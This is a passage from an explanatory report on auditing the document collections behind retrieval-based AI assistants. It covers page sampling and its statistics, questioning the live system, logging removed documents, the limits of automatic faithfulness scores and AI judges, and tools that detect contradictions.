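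Outside testers have found errors by seeing only a system's answers. The tax specialists at LITRG, for example, caught GOV.UK Chat's mistake about a gift of a house because they knew the rule. But testers with so little access usually can't trace an error to its cause, and the experiments with detectors showed that they are also poorly placed to find a hidden purpose.

None of these people can do the whole job, so it is reasonable to divide it. Owners can check individual pages, internal audit can check the owners and the removals, and an outside specialist can write questions. The specialist should write them before seeing the documents, because someone who reads the documents first will tend to ask about what they contain. If the system advises patients or benefit claimants, the specialist should also have a right to see the excluded documents.

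### Preparing the audit

No published study appears to have tested a complete audit procedure for a knowledge base. The steps below combine methods from the experiments with ordinary sampling, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

The auditor starts by listing every document in the search index, with its owner, effective date, expiry date and next review date. The list should come from the index because the original folder may hold a newer text. Comparing the index with the folder will show which files someone updated without updating the index. If a page has no owner or effective date, the auditor sends it to someone who can supply the missing information or removes it from ordinary search until someone does.

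This list also helps the auditor find copies of a rule, which should all appear under one owner. After correcting the main page, the auditor can temporarily hide it from the search and ask the refund question again. If the system still answers, it is using another document, and the auditor can check whether that one is current.

### Sampling the pages

Few organizations can afford to read everything, so the auditor draws a random sample and has someone who knows the current rules check each page. If a share p of the pages is faulty, the chance that n random pages contain no fault is

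(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of pages are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no faulty pages. An auditor who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n pages with no faults, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, or 3/300 here. If the auditor finds one faulty page among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

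An upper limit of 1% still allows 200 faulty pages in a collection of 20,000. That limit is also valid only if the reviewer recognizes every fault. To test this, the auditor can add 20 pages with deliberate errors to the reviewer's sample, but never to the live system. A reviewer who catches only 16 of them probably misses about a fifth of the real faults too, which raises the limit for a sample with no reported faults from 1% to roughly 1.2%.

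It is usually better to weight a sample of pages by how often the system retrieves each one, because a plain random sample is as likely to include a page that nobody reads as one that reaches hundreds of customers a day. In a collection of 10,000 pages, 100 popular ones might account for half of all retrievals. A plain random sample of 300 pages would include about three of these. With 300 weighted draws, about 150 would land on the popular pages. Many would be repeats, so the reviewer would have about 230 different pages to read.

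If none of the weighted draws is faulty, the auditor can be 95% confident that faulty pages make up less than about 1% of retrievals, whatever their share of the collection. The share of retrievals is closer to what customers experience.

If reviewers weight their sample by how often each page is retrieved, they will rarely check pages that people seldom need but that could do serious harm if wrong, such as one giving the dose of a rarely used medicine. These pages need a separate check. Reviewers will also miss any new policy that the retriever fails to find, because a page with no retrievals is never sampled. The owner of each recent policy should ask the system about it and see whether the right page comes up.

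Neither kind of sample can reveal a missing page. The 300 pages come from the collection, so all of them could be correct even if the shop had forgotten to document half of its exceptions. To find gaps, the auditor needs a list of topics the pages should cover, drawn from other sources such as customers' questions, complaints, the product catalog or the relevant laws. Experienced staff can add the exceptions they apply from memory.

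### Questioning the system

A correct page doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the auditor also has to put questions to the live system.

**Questions whose answer changed.** For each rule that changed in the past year or two, the auditor asks what applies today and what applied before the change. To pass, the shop's system must give 60 days for a coat bought this week and 30 days for one bought under the old rule. If the auditor asked only about the current rule, a system that had lost its old documents would pass, although some customers may still have rights under the old rule. The auditor should word each question several ways, since MyCity's answers could change with the word order.

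To test whether a system declines questions that the documents don't answer, an auditor needs someone who knows the documents to confirm that each answer is missing. The auditor mixes these questions with similar ones that the documents do answer, so that a system can't pass by declining everything. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly answers fewer than 5% of unanswerable questions, the system would have to decline 59 out of 59.

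The auditor asks the model the same questions with and without the retrieved passages, in separate conversations. Where the answers differ, a person finds out which is right. On public matters, such as a customer's legal rights, the comparison can expose an outdated or one-sided collection. On the shop's private rules, a difference means very little because the model's unaided answer is only a guess.

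The auditor must also **compare the page with an outside source**, because everything so far could still rest on the operator's own documents. For legal rights, that source is the law or a regulator's guidance. For a rule the shop sets, it could be the signed decision that changed the refund period, or the setting in the payment software that approves refunds. If the software accepts returns for 60 days and the page says 30, the auditor has found an error without relying on the page or its owner.

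When a collection of documents is one-sided, the auditor should ask the questions an unhappy customer would ask. The system will probably answer "What does the warranty cover?" accurately, but "Do I have to pay if this breaks next year?" is more likely to reveal the repairs that the documents leave out. An independent specialist can list the facts a fair answer needs before seeing the system's answer, then count how many appear in it.

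### Recording what leaves the collection

The operator should log every document it removes, with the date, the reason, the person who approved the removal and the replacement document. Someone other than the approver should keep the log and a copy of each removed document. Most entries will be routine, such as an expired price list, but an auditor can search the log for patterns that no single removal would reveal.

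For example, if half the product reports in a collection are unfavorable and somebody removes ten at random, all ten will be unfavorable only about once in a thousand times. If all ten were unfavorable, there may be an innocent reason, perhaps that they contained customers' names. But it would be reasonable to ask what the reason was and why nobody replaced the reports with anonymous versions.

A company can avoid this check by never adding the unfavorable reports, so the auditor also needs a list of what the company holds outside the knowledge base. For product trials, this could come from laboratory invoices or a register of trials, since a company that paid for ten trials should be able to produce ten reports. Such a list won't reveal a problem that staff were afraid to write down, but confidential interviews might. These are likely to work better if the interviewer doesn't report to the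 manager responsible for the product.

The first audit will take the most work. Afterward, the auditor can rerun the questions whenever someone changes the model, the retriever or a large part of the collection. Someone must update the answer key before each rerun.

### Why automatic scores are not enough

Operators who hope to replace much of this work with a faithfulness score, which software can calculate for every answer, would still need another way to find outdated pages and missing exceptions, because the score does not detect them. It also missed most of the wrong-session answers in the experiments by Shams.

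Using another model as a judge of correctness brings further problems. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human graders on 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. The average was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.90 among the people themselves. If half the answers were correct, so that chance agreement was 50%, this would mean disagreeing on about five of the 50 answers instead of two or three.

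That difference is small, and GPT-4o is an old model. The cause is more concerning than the size, because GPT-4o sometimes relied on what it had learned in training, as it did with the toothache advice. A judge that does this could mark the shop's correct but unusual 60-day period as wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias may be worse in stronger models, because GPT-5.2 also had trouble setting conflicting information aside, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

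An AI judge that checks answers only against the organization's documents will approve outdated answers when the documents are outdated. Judges are still useful for routine comparisons once a person has written a correct and current reference answer, especially if people regrade a random sample. They can also sort thousands of answers so that specialists read the doubtful ones first.

### Tools that look for contradictions

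Software can also search the documents for contradictions before any customer asks a question. Comparing every page with every other soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 pages make almost 50 million pairs. Instead, a tool can take one claim, search the collection for passages on the same subject, and ask a language model whether any of them contradict the claim.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani and colleagues at Stanford University tested CLAIRE, a system that looks for conflicting claims in Wikipedia and shows a human editor the evidence. In a study, experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same amount of time when they used CLAIRE. The researchers also used it to estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there.

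The tools did less well without a person. On a set of real Wikipedia inconsistencies, the best fully automatic system had an AUROC of 75.1%. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would get 50%. Newer models may do better, but company documents have difficulties that are less common in an encyclopedia, such as separate rules for two countries that only appear to contradict each other.

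False alarms will probably take up much of the staff's time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages contain a claim that conflicts with another page. A tool that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 pages will produce 575 alerts, of which about one in seven is real. Owners who spend a week dismissing false alerts may stop reading them. An operator can reduce the time spent on false alerts by starting with the most frequently retrieved pages and by recording which country, product and period each rule covers.

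A tool of this kind might have caught the conflict on Air Canada's website if it had checked the chatbot's replies as well as the pages. It could also find the shop's two refund pages, though someone would still have to decide which one is in force. If the shop has only the old page, or has deleted the one on free repairs, the tool has nothing to compare and will report no contradiction.
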